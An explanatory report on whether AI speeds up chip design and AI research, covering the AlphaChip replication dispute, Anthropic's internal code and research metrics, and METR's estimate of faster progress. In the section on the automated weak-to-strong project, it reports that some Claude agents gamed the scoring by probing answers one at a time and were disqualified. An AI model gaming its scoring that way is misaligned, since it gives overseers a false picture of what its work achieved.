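Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, describe the method in detail. It works roughly like this:

1. A program divides the block into a grid and groups the standard cells into several hundred clusters, so that there are fewer pieces to handle.
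2. A neural network takes in the list of components and connections and chooses a grid cell for the first macro, then the second, and so on.
3. Another program positions the clusters. It pulls connected pieces together and pushes overlapping ones apart.
4. The program scores the finished layout, and the network learns from the score.

The score is a cost, so lower is better:

cost = wire length + 0.5 × density + 0.5 × congestion

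Wire length is the average estimated length of the wires, scaled to the size of the block. Density measures how full the most crowded tenth of the grid cells are. Congestion measures how much of the wiring space is in use in the worst places. Together, these measures stand in for the qualities engineers care about, such as power use and whether signals arrive on time, because the full design software takes far longer to run.

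The network can start from scratch on each block, or it can first train on other blocks, which is called pre-training. Google pre-trained AlphaChip on 20 TPU blocks.

Researchers call the network an agent because it learns by reinforcement learning, but it only chooses positions for macros. Engineers set its goal and scoring, as they do for AlphaEvolve. Withholding autonomy would therefore not make AlphaChip less effective. But it is not a reasoning model, so its success or failure provides little evidence about the value of good advice.

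### What Google claimed

Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues at Google published the method in *Nature* in June 2021. They wrote that in under six hours it produced layouts "superior or comparable to those produced by humans in all key metrics". They tested it on five TPU blocks against human designers and two older kinds of software.

Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* (2024) says that AlphaChip does in hours what takes people weeks or months. By 2024 Google had used its layouts in three more generations of TPU. *That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024) lists 10 layouts in TPU v5e, 15 in v5p and 25 in Trillium. Google also adopted seven for its Axion processor, and the chip company MediaTek extended the method for its own designs. Goldie and colleagues say that AlphaChip beat human experts by a wider margin with each TPU generation,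 and that it took a long time to persuade the TPU team to trust its layouts.

### The 2023 replication

Google released code for the method in January 2022 but kept the TPU blocks private and supplied some of the code only as compiled programs. Cheng and colleagues, at the University of California, San Diego, worked out what the compiled parts did and wrote their own versions. They then tested Google's code on three public designs, each in two manufacturing technologies.

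One of the competing methods was simulated annealing, which dates from the 1980s. It starts with any layout and makes random changes, such as swapping two macros. It keeps the changes that help. To avoid getting stuck, it also keeps some that make the layout worse, but fewer as it goes on.

Cheng and colleagues found that annealing achieved a lower cost than Google's method in four of the six cases and shorter wires in five. Google's method did better on timing in four, measured by the total lateness of signals. Human experts generally did better on the two larger designs. A commercial tool from Cadence, which makes chip design software, produced shorter wires than Google's method in all six.

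Cheng and colleagues also discovered a step that the *Nature* paper had not mentioned. Before AlphaChip started, Google's code used a rough layout from commercial software to help group the standard cells. They found that the wires were 7–10% shorter with this layout than with a meaningless one that put every component at the same point. AlphaChip's results might therefore be partly due to the commercial software.

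### Markov's analysis

In *The False Dawn*, Markov (2023) combined these results with an unpublished study by a second team at Google. That study matters because the team had access to 20 TPU blocks and outsiders did not. It found that annealing usually beat AlphaChip in less time, and that pre-training made little difference.

Markov also criticised the *Nature* paper for relying on only five blocks when timing results vary a lot from run to run, and for not saying how skilled the human designers were or how hard they had tried. The six hours also left out pre-training, which took 48 hours by Google's account. That omission matters less if one round of pre-training serves many blocks. Spread over the 25 layouts in Trillium, 48 hours would add about two hours to each.

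Markov also points to a 2023 open contest in macro placement, where the top six teams all used traditional methods without machine learning. This is weak evidence about AlphaChip, because Google did not enter and the contest penalised slow programs.

Markov suggests two reasons why Google might use AlphaChip even if rival tools are better: companies often use their own tools anyway, and Google may have used AlphaChip only on blocks that don't limit the chip's speed. Goldie and colleagues call this absurd. They argue that TPUs are a multi-billion-dollar project and that Google cares far more about the chips' efficiency than about a research paper.

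### Google's replies

Goldie and colleagues argue that the San Diego team did not test the method *Nature* had published. They make these main objections:

| Objection to the 2023 study | Google's reason |
|---|---|
| No pre-training | Learning from earlier blocks is the method's main advantage |
| Too little computing power | The study used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16 |
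| Training stopped too early | On four designs, the training curves had not settled |
| Old manufacturing technology | The designs used 45 nm and 12 nm processes, and wires get congested in different ways below 10 nm |
| A misleading test of the initial layout | Putting everything at one point produced badly formed clusters |
| An unfair commercial rival | Cadence's tool came out years later and could have built on AlphaChip |

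"That Chip Has Sailed" compares the study's lack of pre-training to testing AlphaGo without letting it see a game of Go first. On one public design, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach the results a pre-trained one reached in six. The paper also reports a corrected test of the initial layout, which left out the step that used it, and the results hardly changed.

The strongest evidence for AlphaChip is a blind test from May 2020. For each of 20 TPU blocks, the responsible engineer ranked layouts without knowing which method had produced them, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial tool on 13 blocks, lost on 4 and tied on 3. It beat another on 15, lost on 1 and tied on 4. It produced the best layout most often, followed by human experts. The test used the relevant blocks and judged the final results, but nobody outside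 Google can check it. Licence terms also prevented Google from publishing a comparison with the commercial tools.

Goldie and colleagues reject the second Google team's study too. An internal committee had decided that the study's experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee short scripts that made AlphaChip beat the study's annealing program.

### A second replication with pre-training

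The San Diego researchers responded with a peer-reviewed update, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, with evidence up to November 2025. They used the pre-trained network that Google had released in 2024, ten times as many processes to gather experience as before, and twice the recommended amount of training. Cheng and colleagues kept to eight GPUs because Google's researchers had recommended that setup. They also added designs in 7 nm technology, including a small processor called Ariane, the only block for which Google had published data.

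The table shows results for Ariane and for a larger public design, BlackParrot, also at 7 nm.

| Method | BlackParrot, wire length | Google's Ariane, estimated wire length | Google's Ariane, cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip from scratch | 11.4 m | 0.96 m | 0.772 |
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 8.9 m | 0.94 m | 0.761 |
| Simulated annealing | 7.3 m | 0.80 m | 0.750 |
| Human experts | 6.5 m | 0.93 m | 1.126 |
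| Cadence's tool | 6.1 m | 0.75 m | 0.946 |

Google was right that pre-training matters. Pre-training shortened the wires in the BlackParrot design by 22%, and on a version of Ariane four times the normal size, training worked only after pre-training. But this didn't make AlphaChip the best method. Across nine cases, simulated annealing did better than pre-trained AlphaChip on the cost function in six and produced shorter wires in seven. AlphaChip did better on timing in more than half of the cases. Human experts usually produced the best layouts for the larger designs.

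A mistake in running Google's code is an unlikely explanation, because Cheng and colleagues used it to get a better score on Ariane than Google did in its published run (0.761 versus 0.787, where lower is better).

Google was also right about the initial layout, since removing it did no harm with the newer code and a different version of Ariane. The objection to Cadence's tool is weaker, because a 2019 version, which predates AlphaChip's first public description in 2020, gave similar results to the 2021 version.

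The Ariane column also shows why the choice of cost function matters. Pre-trained AlphaChip's cost is 0.092 for wire length, plus half of 0.509 for density and half of 0.829 for congestion, so wire length makes up only about 12% of the total. Cadence's tool produced wires 21% shorter than AlphaChip's, but its cost was higher because its layout was more crowded. In a separate test, Cheng and colleagues found almost no relationship between cost and timing in the finished design, at least among layouts that already had a low cost. Goldie and colleagues had replied to a similar finding in 2023 that a weak relationship is normal in machine learning, since language models also learn from a noisy signal when they guess the next word. Even if that is normal, a weak relationship means that a lower cost isn't good evidence of a better chip.

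AlphaChip was also much slower, taking 58 hours on BlackParrot, compared with about 10 hours for annealing and 40 minutes for Cadence's tool. At the cloud prices Cheng and colleagues give, the AlphaChip run cost roughly $1,900 and the annealing run $31. Both amounts are trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a chip, and the quality of the layout matters far more.

Both sides could be right about their own test blocks. Markov cites a follow-up by Google researchers in which pre-training on varied TPU blocks saved time without improving the final layouts, while pre-training on earlier versions of the same block improved them somewhat. Google repeatedly designs similar blocks, so AlphaChip might be very useful there and still do worse than annealing on an unfamiliar design. *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* (2026) credits AlphaChip with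 being the first to treat macro placement as a reinforcement learning problem but says that it learns inefficiently. The paper favours using human experts' layouts to learn what makes a layout good.

### *Nature* and the courts

In September 2023, *Nature* added a note to the paper warning that critics had questioned its performance claims. The journal investigated and arranged a second peer review. The commentator who had introduced the paper in *Nature* retracted the commentary. According to Goldie and colleagues, a *Nature* editor told them in April 2024 that there was "little that actually needs correcting". In September 2024, *Nature* published an addendum and removed the warning.

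The addendum included results for one more TPU block. Markov's published version of the analysis, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024), replies that these results settle none of the main concerns, because the block is also private. It adds that Google released the pre-trained network without its training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the network was trained on a test design.

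*Nature*'s decision is evidence against the misconduct accusations, but it doesn't show that AlphaChip beats the tools it was later compared with. Satrajit Chatterjee, who worked on the second Google team's study, sued Google in California for wrongful termination after it fired him in March 2022. He said he had reported suspected fraud in the AlphaChip research. In August 2023, a judge allowed the case to continue, which did not require deciding whether his suspicion was justified. A Google investigator said in a sworn statement that Chatterjee had admitted having no evidence of fraud. Goldie and colleagues deny any misconduct.

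Few of the people involved are neutral. Markov helped write the second team's study and works for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Goldie and colleagues complain that the published analysis disclosed neither fact, though both appear in a longer version from April 2024. Andrew Kahng, one of the San Diego researchers, reviewed the original paper for *Nature*, helped develop one of the programs that Google's researchers claimed to beat, and supervised Markov's doctorate. Goldie and Mirhoseini have since founded a company to design chips with AI.

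### A test that could settle it

The dispute is about whether AlphaChip's layouts are better than the best alternatives, especially on TPU blocks. Nobody disputes that AlphaChip can produce working layouts or that Google has used some of them in its chips. Google says that another of its teams reproduced the original results, but Cheng and colleagues knew of no published reproduction by outsiders as of November 2025.

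A convincing test would need perhaps twenty modern blocks that none of the competitors had seen. It could follow the 2023 contest, whose organisers released 140 designs for practice, judged the entries on 198 hidden ones, and published those afterwards. Each method's developers would run it themselves, so that nobody could blame a poor result on a bad setup. The judges would then complete each design, measure power and timing, and rank the results without knowing which method had produced them. Running each method several times on each block would show how much the results depend on chance.

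A fair test of AlphaChip would include earlier versions of some of the test blocks in its practice set. If AlphaChip beat annealing only on those blocks, its advantage would be in redesigning familiar blocks. If it lost on both familiar and new blocks, the TPU layouts would be poor evidence that AI had improved hardware, since annealing might have done as well.

The main obstacle is secrecy. Goldie and colleagues say they know of no open designs for the most advanced manufacturing processes, and companies keep their own designs private. Google could get around this by releasing a few blocks from TPUs it no longer makes.

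### What faster floorplanning would save

Even if Google is right about everything, and AlphaChip does better work in hours than people do in months, it would speed up only one stage of a long process. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Ricursive Intelligence* says that designing a chip takes 12 to 24 months with older manufacturing processes and 18 to 36 months with the latest ones. Lightspeed's *Investing in Ricursive Intelligence* (2026) gives two to three years for the fastest chips. Both firms have invested in Goldie and Mirhoseini's company and have a reason to make chip design sound slow, but their ranges are similar.

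Floorplanning's share of that time is harder to find because, as Markov points out, the *Nature* paper did not break down the design time by stage. If a chip takes 24 months to design and the rest of the work has to wait one month for floorplanning, then by Amdahl's law, instant floorplanning would make the design process 4% faster. With a three-month wait, the speedup would be 14%, and with a six-month wait, 33%. The real saving could be smaller, because different engineers can lay out different blocks at the same time.

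Google's design dates show no obvious acceleration. It finalised the designs containing AlphaChip's layouts in August 2020 for TPU v5e, September 2021 for v5p and October 2022 for Trillium. Both gaps were 13 months, although the number of AlphaChip layouts rose from 10 to 25. This is weak evidence, because there are only two gaps, the chips also became more complex, and Google may plan its releases around demand. But if floorplanning had been the main delay, one might expect the second gap to be shorter.

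Improving chip layouts could matter more than producing them faster. If better layouts let each chip do 5% more work, a company would have 5% more experiment compute from the same number of chips. In Greenblatt's formula, that raises the pace of software progress by about 2%. The 5% is hypothetical because Google has not published how much AlphaChip improved any finished TPU.

AI could save much more time by also helping with the rest of the design. OpenAI designed its first chip, Jalapeño, with the chip company Broadcom. Roach (2026) reports in *‘This is how AI should be used’* that OpenAI cut the usual development time in half with help from AI. According to *RSI 的新闭环* (2026), on the Chinese news site Huxiu, the design took about nine months instead of the usual 18 to 24. OpenAI says in *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (November 2026) that its models improved circuits used in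 the chip. But these accounts don't separate AI's contribution from the effects of Broadcom's experience or a simpler design. Jalapeño is also designed for running models, not training them.

AlphaChip's creators are also moving beyond layout. Peddie reports in *AI firm uses AI to speed up chip design* that Goldie and Mirhoseini's company, Ricursive Intelligence, had raised $335 million by January 2026 and aims to cut chip design from years to weeks. Faster floorplanning alone could not achieve that. The company says in *Introducing Ripple-65B Preview, a Frontier Open-Weight Model* that a language model now powers its design platform. It has released a general-purpose version of the model, which it promotes mainly for its skill as a coding agent.

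A non-autonomous model could do some of this work, such as searching for faster or smaller circuits in a propose-and-test loop. Engineers would still have to decide what the chip should do and fix problems that affect several blocks at once. A factory would then have to make the chip, and the company would have to install it. If those last two steps took 12 months, halving a 24-month design phase would cut the total from 36 months to 24, and each generation of chips would arrive 1.5 times as fast. If instant floorplanning saved one month, the total would fall only to 35 months.

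## Research output before and after AI could act on its own

AlphaChip and AlphaEvolve do narrow jobs in which people or fixed programs decide the next step. Anthropic's staff have used Claude across AI research in general, first as an adviser in a chat window and later as an agent. The company's records therefore come closest to a direct comparison of advising with acting, although Claude also became much better at reasoning over the same years.

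### Anthropic's output of code

Anthropic counts how many lines each engineer merges per day into its shared production code. The number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code and not only suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when Claude could work alone for longer.

| Period | How staff used Claude | Code per engineer (2024 = 1) | Claude's share of the code |
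|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–2024 | Copied snippets from a chat window | 1 | Low single digits |
| 2025 | Let it edit files and run code | Rising | Rising |
| April–June 2026 | Gave it hours of work at a time | 8 | Over 80% (May) |
| July–September 2026 | Mostly directed and reviewed its work | Over 45 | Over 90% (September) |

The last row comes from Anthropic's October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. As Montoro (2026) explains in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, the filing doesn't define "contribution", so it could mean a line, an edit or a group of edits. The definition can change the figure a lot. In 2025, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines Anthropic merged, but probably closer to 90% of all useful code if single-use scripts count.

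The last two rows may therefore measure different things. If they measure the same thing, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter, after taking about a year and a half to rise eightfold.

Lines of code also overstate what engineers achieve, as Anthropic accepts. AI makes it easy to write code of little value, so Redwood Research guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast.

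By Kwa's method, the eightfold rise in code made software progress 1.77 times as fast, and a 45-fold rise would make it 2.8 times as fast. If Anthropic's judgement in August was right, much of the extra code added little. The fourfold gain in output in the staff poll and the doubled pace of progress in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) are also far smaller than the growth in code.

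### The work that Claude leads

The amount of code doesn't show who decides what to do. To address that, Anthropic estimated in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, chat messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude studied how staff did each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated AI's part in it on a scale from Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI "leads" when it does most of a task from a general instruction and people only supervise. Claude at least collaborated on over 90% of the work but did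 none of it fully autonomously.

This estimate measures how people and Claude divided the work, not how fast the work went. Claude also rated its own contribution, and July's tasks probably include some that staff took on only because AI had made them easy.

In February, people led over 99% of the work, although code output had already been climbing for a year. So the early part of the rise happened while people chose what to do and Claude worked out the details. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) similarly found that, in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, people made most of the decisions about what to do and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. If Anthropic withheld autonomy, people would still decide what to do and would take back some of the decisions about how to do it.

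People could not take back every small step from AI agents. Anthropic analysed more than a billion decisions by its agents in August 2026. At one second each, approving them would have taken over 1,700 people working full-time for the month. A model that only answers questions would need far fewer approvals, because one answer can contain a whole program.

### Nine agents and two researchers

In April 2026, Anthropic published a project in which agents did almost all of the research themselves. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, gave them an open problem in AI safety: how to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker one. The weak teacher stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI that is smarter than they are. The score is the share of a performance gap that a method recovers:

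gap recovered = (student's score − teacher's score) / (best possible score − teacher's score)

The best possible score is what the strong model achieves after training on correct answers. If the teacher gets 60% of answers right and the best possible score is 80%, a method that brings the strong model to 70% recovers half the gap.

Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% in five days. The copies proposed ideas, ran experiments and shared their findings. Their work took 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000.

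The comparison favours the agents because they started with the researchers' code and had about seven times as many working hours, if the researchers worked eight hours a day. They could also submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some found correct answers by changing one answer at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the entries in which agents gamed the scoring.

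Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the agents' methods had mixed results in new settings. The best method recovered 94% of the gap on mathematics problems and 47% on coding problems that the agents had not used to develop it. But a trial on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic had also picked a problem that was unusually easy to automate because it has one objective score.

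A later project suggests that such methods can work on larger models. Anthropic had automated researchers look for ways to fix ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models. On deception, they closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance, compared with 20% for human researchers. The fixes still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large as the ones the automated researchers had used.

The development runs for the April project give some evidence about the effect of autonomy itself. Wen and colleagues made the agents follow a fixed sequence from ideas to plans, code, tests and analysis. The agents did worse than when they chose their own steps, because they rushed into full experiments without first running a small test of the assumption behind an idea. Results were much worse when Claude wrote a long list of specific ideas in advance. Many of the ideas sounded good but failed, and the agents wasted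 compute on them.

Wen and colleagues did not repeat these comparisons at full scale. The comparisons also show the drawbacks of a rigid plan more clearly than those of human approval. After a disappointing first result, a researcher could ask a non-autonomous model what to try next, and the model could suggest the cheap test.

Human approval would still have slowed the project down. The 800 hours come to about 89 per agent. If people had to be present throughout and worked 40-hour weeks, the work would have taken a little over two weeks instead of five days, assuming they kept up with all nine agents. It could have taken less time, because each training run lasted up to two hours and could have finished after people went home.

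People also gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as changing how much weight each piece of training data gets. This took very little time, but without it the agents soon settled on similar ideas and scored a little under three times as high as the researchers, instead of over four times.

### Whether autonomy made the difference

Anthropic's history covers only two of the four combinations needed to separate better reasoning from the freedom to act.

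| | Claude only advises | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|
| Models of 2023–2024 | Output stays flat | Hardly tried |
| Models of 2026 | Hardly tried | Output rises 8-fold, then perhaps 45-fold |

The models improved greatly between the top row and the bottom one. In March 2024, Claude 3 Opus could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. Two years later, Claude Opus 4.6 could complete tasks that take twelve hours. Epoch AI found that the best scores on its index of AI capabilities began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when reasoning models appeared and ten months before Claude Code did. Anthropic released Claude Code on the same day as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its first reasoning model, so it is unclear from the timing of the rise in 2025 whether Claude Code or the new model caused it.

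The years when merged code stayed flat are also only weak evidence that advice is useless, because a record of merged code would miss most of the value of good advice. If a researcher uses a model to find out why a training run failed or to recognize that an experiment is a bad idea, that help adds no code and may mean the researcher writes less of it.

Once Claude could run code, it could get error messages without an engineer pasting them in, and it could choose what to run next. Only choosing what to run next requires autonomy, since a fixed program can return errors to a model, as in the KernelBench tests.

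The slowdown in METR's early-2025 trial and the later jump in Claude Code users' output with Claude Opus 4.5 suggest that a model's ability to act on its own helps little until the model reasons well. Neither finding shows how much less useful a strong model is when it can only advise.

The best argument that autonomy mattered is the amount of code Anthropic produced. Suppose an engineer used to merge 100 lines a day and now merges 4,500. Reading them at 500 lines an hour would take nine hours, so nobody could check every line and still do the rest of the job. Anthropic could not have produced so much code if AI had lacked autonomy and people had read everything. But if most of the extra lines add little, losing them might have reduced progress much less than it reduced the amount of code.

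Anthropic has no comparable group of engineers who got the new models but kept using them only through chat, and its staff, chips and working habits changed too. Programmers elsewhere can't serve as a control group either, because they were also adopting better models and agents. GitHub received about a billion commits in 2025, and by mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a pace of roughly 14 billion a year. That growth makes it less likely that Anthropic's rise is a quirk of its own records, but it doesn't show how much of the rise came from better reasoning and how much from autonomy.

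### Testing the same model with and without autonomy

A company could separate them by giving all its teams the same model, its best one, and randomly assigning each research project one of these arrangements:

- **Chat:** the model answers questions, and people run everything.
- **Loop:** the model works in a propose-and-test loop.
- **Approval:** the model works directly in the company's systems, but a person approves each experiment before it starts.
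- **Autonomy:** the model chooses and runs its own experiments until the project ends.

Each project would get the same number of researchers and chips, the same deadline and the same access to past results. The approval group would separate two delays that a chat window combines: copying text back and forth, and waiting for a person to decide. Adding chat and autonomy groups that use a 2024 model would fill in the rest of the table above.

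The company could test each project's best improvement on a larger model that the team had not used, and have people who don't know the team's arrangement judge the result. Counting code would defeat the purpose. Some projects should have no single score to optimise, since most evidence that agents work well comes from problems that have one.

The trial would need to be fairly large because some teams produce much more than others. If about one team in six produces at least 1.65 times as much as the median team, then under standard statistical assumptions the trial would need about 24 projects in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that autonomy makes research 1.5 times as productive. If autonomy made research only 1.2 times as productive, the trial would need about 120 projects in each group for the same chance of detecting it.

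Repeating the weak-to-strong project would be a cheaper way to start. Ten runs under each of the four arrangements would cost about $720,000 at April's prices, plus the researchers' time. The scoring would have to be harder to game. The results would apply only to research with a clear goal and short experiments, where autonomy probably saves the most time.

Either trial would show how much research speed a company loses by withholding autonomy from its AI. To measure how much the restricted AI still speeds up research, the company would also need a group that works without AI, and METR has found that many developers refuse to work that way.

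## METR's measurement of faster progress at Anthropic

Without such a trial, an outsider can still check whether a company's models are improving faster than before. METR did this at Anthropic and published its assessment in November 2026. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI was responsible for most of the speedup. Readers can check only part of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

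### What METR saw and what it could publish

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equal to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, including scores for models that Anthropic had not released. METR did not ask to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

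Anthropic could redact anything not already public, and said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could tell readers where a redaction mattered to its conclusions, but not what the missing evidence was. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which outsiders would need to work out how much AI had contributed.

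The public version of Anthropic's August risk report left out how close Anthropic's estimate was to a doubling of research speed. It said that AI had not yet made research twice as fast. According to Brinsa, the private version put the central estimate of the speedup just below a factor of two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also found it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one indicator in the private report implied a factor of 1.97. The public statement was consistent with all of these figures.

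Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry and says that Anthropic commissioned the assessment. METR says it took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Claude models for free, mostly to analyse data. One member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR also admits that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

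### The capability index

METR's main public measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Single tests are a poor guide to long-term progress because the best models soon get nearly everything right. The index combines many tests by giving each model an ability C and each test a difficulty D. Epoch AI's version assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

where k is how sharply scores rise with ability on that test. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty should score 50%. A program finds the values of C, D and k that best fit all the known scores. This makes it possible to compare two models that never took the same test, as long as other models took tests in common with each of them. The pace of progress is how fast the ability of a company's best models rises over time. For models that Anthropic never released, METR could use the date when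 most of its staff got access.

The scale has no natural unit, though. Suppose the best models go from solving two-hour tasks to day-long tasks in one year, and from day-long to week-long tasks in the next. Whether progress has sped up depends on how much harder a week-long task is than a day-long one, and researchers have to make an assumption about that.

Anthropic's version also uses a different set of tests. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, could not get a clear explanation of the difference, but guesses that Anthropic's index has more coding and agent tasks and that Epoch's depends more on mathematics at the top end. If so, Anthropic's index partly measures how well models act on their own, and a developer who withheld autonomy would not be trying to improve that ability. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, raises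 the possibility that Anthropic optimises its models more heavily for its internal tests, which would inflate their scores.

### How much faster

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 (earlier pace = 1) |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's models | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

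A pace of 1.9 means that Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one. The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the uncertainty from the choice of models or the assumption about how much harder the hard tasks are. Changing such choices gives estimates from 1.1, which is hardly a speedup, to 2.9. METR found that most of the alternatives fit the data about equally well, so the test scores do little to narrow the range.

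METR gives two possible reasons why the estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is too high. Or other companies may tune their models more closely to the tests, which would make the comparison misleading.

Anthropic's progress may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later pace look more impressive. With only public models, the speedup could have been a single jump when Mythos Preview appeared. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* had suggested that this jump might be temporary, since Mythos Preview seemed to belong to a new class of larger models. The later unreleased models, however, made a lasting change look more likely. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they raised the estimate of the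 speedup from about 1.7 to 1.9.

Not everyone on METR's team agreed with its overall judgement, which also relies on the redacted evidence. Still, a doubling is well above what some informed outsiders had predicted. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

### How much of the speedup came from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, but says this estimate is very uncertain. It thinks other factors probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

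Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speedup was due to AI. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to code, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest reason.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests a different cause, reasoning training, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong. In 2024, the best scores on Epoch's index began rising about twice as fast. Almost all of that acceleration came from OpenAI, which had begun training reasoning models on a large scale. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, when their rate of progress also roughly doubled. Anthropic may therefore just have got the same benefit a year later. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speedup, because agents were still poor in 2024.

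METR's 80% refers to the pace in October 2026, not the change a year earlier. But OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, so Anthropic's continued fast progress fits either explanation. A second acceleration at OpenAI would be better evidence for METR's view, because OpenAI's staff also use coding agents heavily. nostalgebraist sees only one speedup at each company, though the data are sparse and noisy. METR may have had good reasons to reject the other explanation, but Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for crediting AI.

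### Cotra's inference from progress to labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) estimates that it has sped them up about tenfold. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence.

1. AI progress comes from better software and more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, software progress has to more than double to double the total. It must be 2.5 times as fast if software normally accounts for two thirds of progress, and 3 times as fast if it accounts for half. Because the size of the speedup and AI's part in it are uncertain, Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
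2. Software progress depends on experiment compute as well as labour. If the two matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of the speedup, which gives 4 to 9.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the uplift has to keep growing just to hold the new pace. After several months, Cotra thinks, it may need to be about 10.

In an invented example of the third step, research effort has to grow 1.5-fold with each year's worth of progress to keep the same pace, because further progress gets harder. Normal growth in staff and chips provides that increase each year. If the company now makes a year's worth of progress every six months, effort has to grow 1.5-fold in six months, but normal growth supplies only a factor of about 1.22. AI has to supply the remaining factor of about 1.22. If all of this comes from labour, the labour uplift has to grow by the square of 1.22, or about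 1.5. An uplift that began at 6.25 would have to reach about 9.4 within half a year.

Cotra calls the figure of ten very uncertain but notes that it is close to what Anthropic's staff report. In informal Slack polls answered with emoji, staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast.

The match is weaker support than it looks. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. If the gap between speed and value were as large as in METR's survey of technical workers, working 12 times as fast would increase value by about 6 to 8 times. That increase is still large and falls within the range Cotra gives before accounting for ideas becoming harder to find.

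### Tadepalli's case for experiment compute

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute grew no faster than before. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that it probably did grow faster. If researchers can code ten ideas in the time one used to take, a company has a strong reason to give them more chips to test those ideas. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the acceleration, but that does not rule out faster growth in experiment compute.

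Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, with exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for compute. If AI multiplies labour by some factor and the company multiplies experiment compute by the same factor, labour deserves 55% of the credit and compute 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and experiment compute with 36%, with 20% coming from other causes. When progress doubles, these shares correspond to

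2^0.44 × 2^0.36 × 2^0.20 ≈ 1.36 × 1.28 × 1.15 ≈ 2

So AI labour alone would have made progress about 1.36 times as fast, or 1.74 times as fast if AI accounted for the full 80%.

The split assumes a constant cost for extra compute. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the argument, reports that AI would get 80% of the credit only if the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling. Under Tadepalli's formula, a company with ten times the labour would then buy only about twice the experiment compute, not ten times. Costs could well rise, because a company short of chips has to take them from training or from paying customers. But if researchers and chips are complements, AI's share stays below 75% even when the cost rises fourfold with every doubling.

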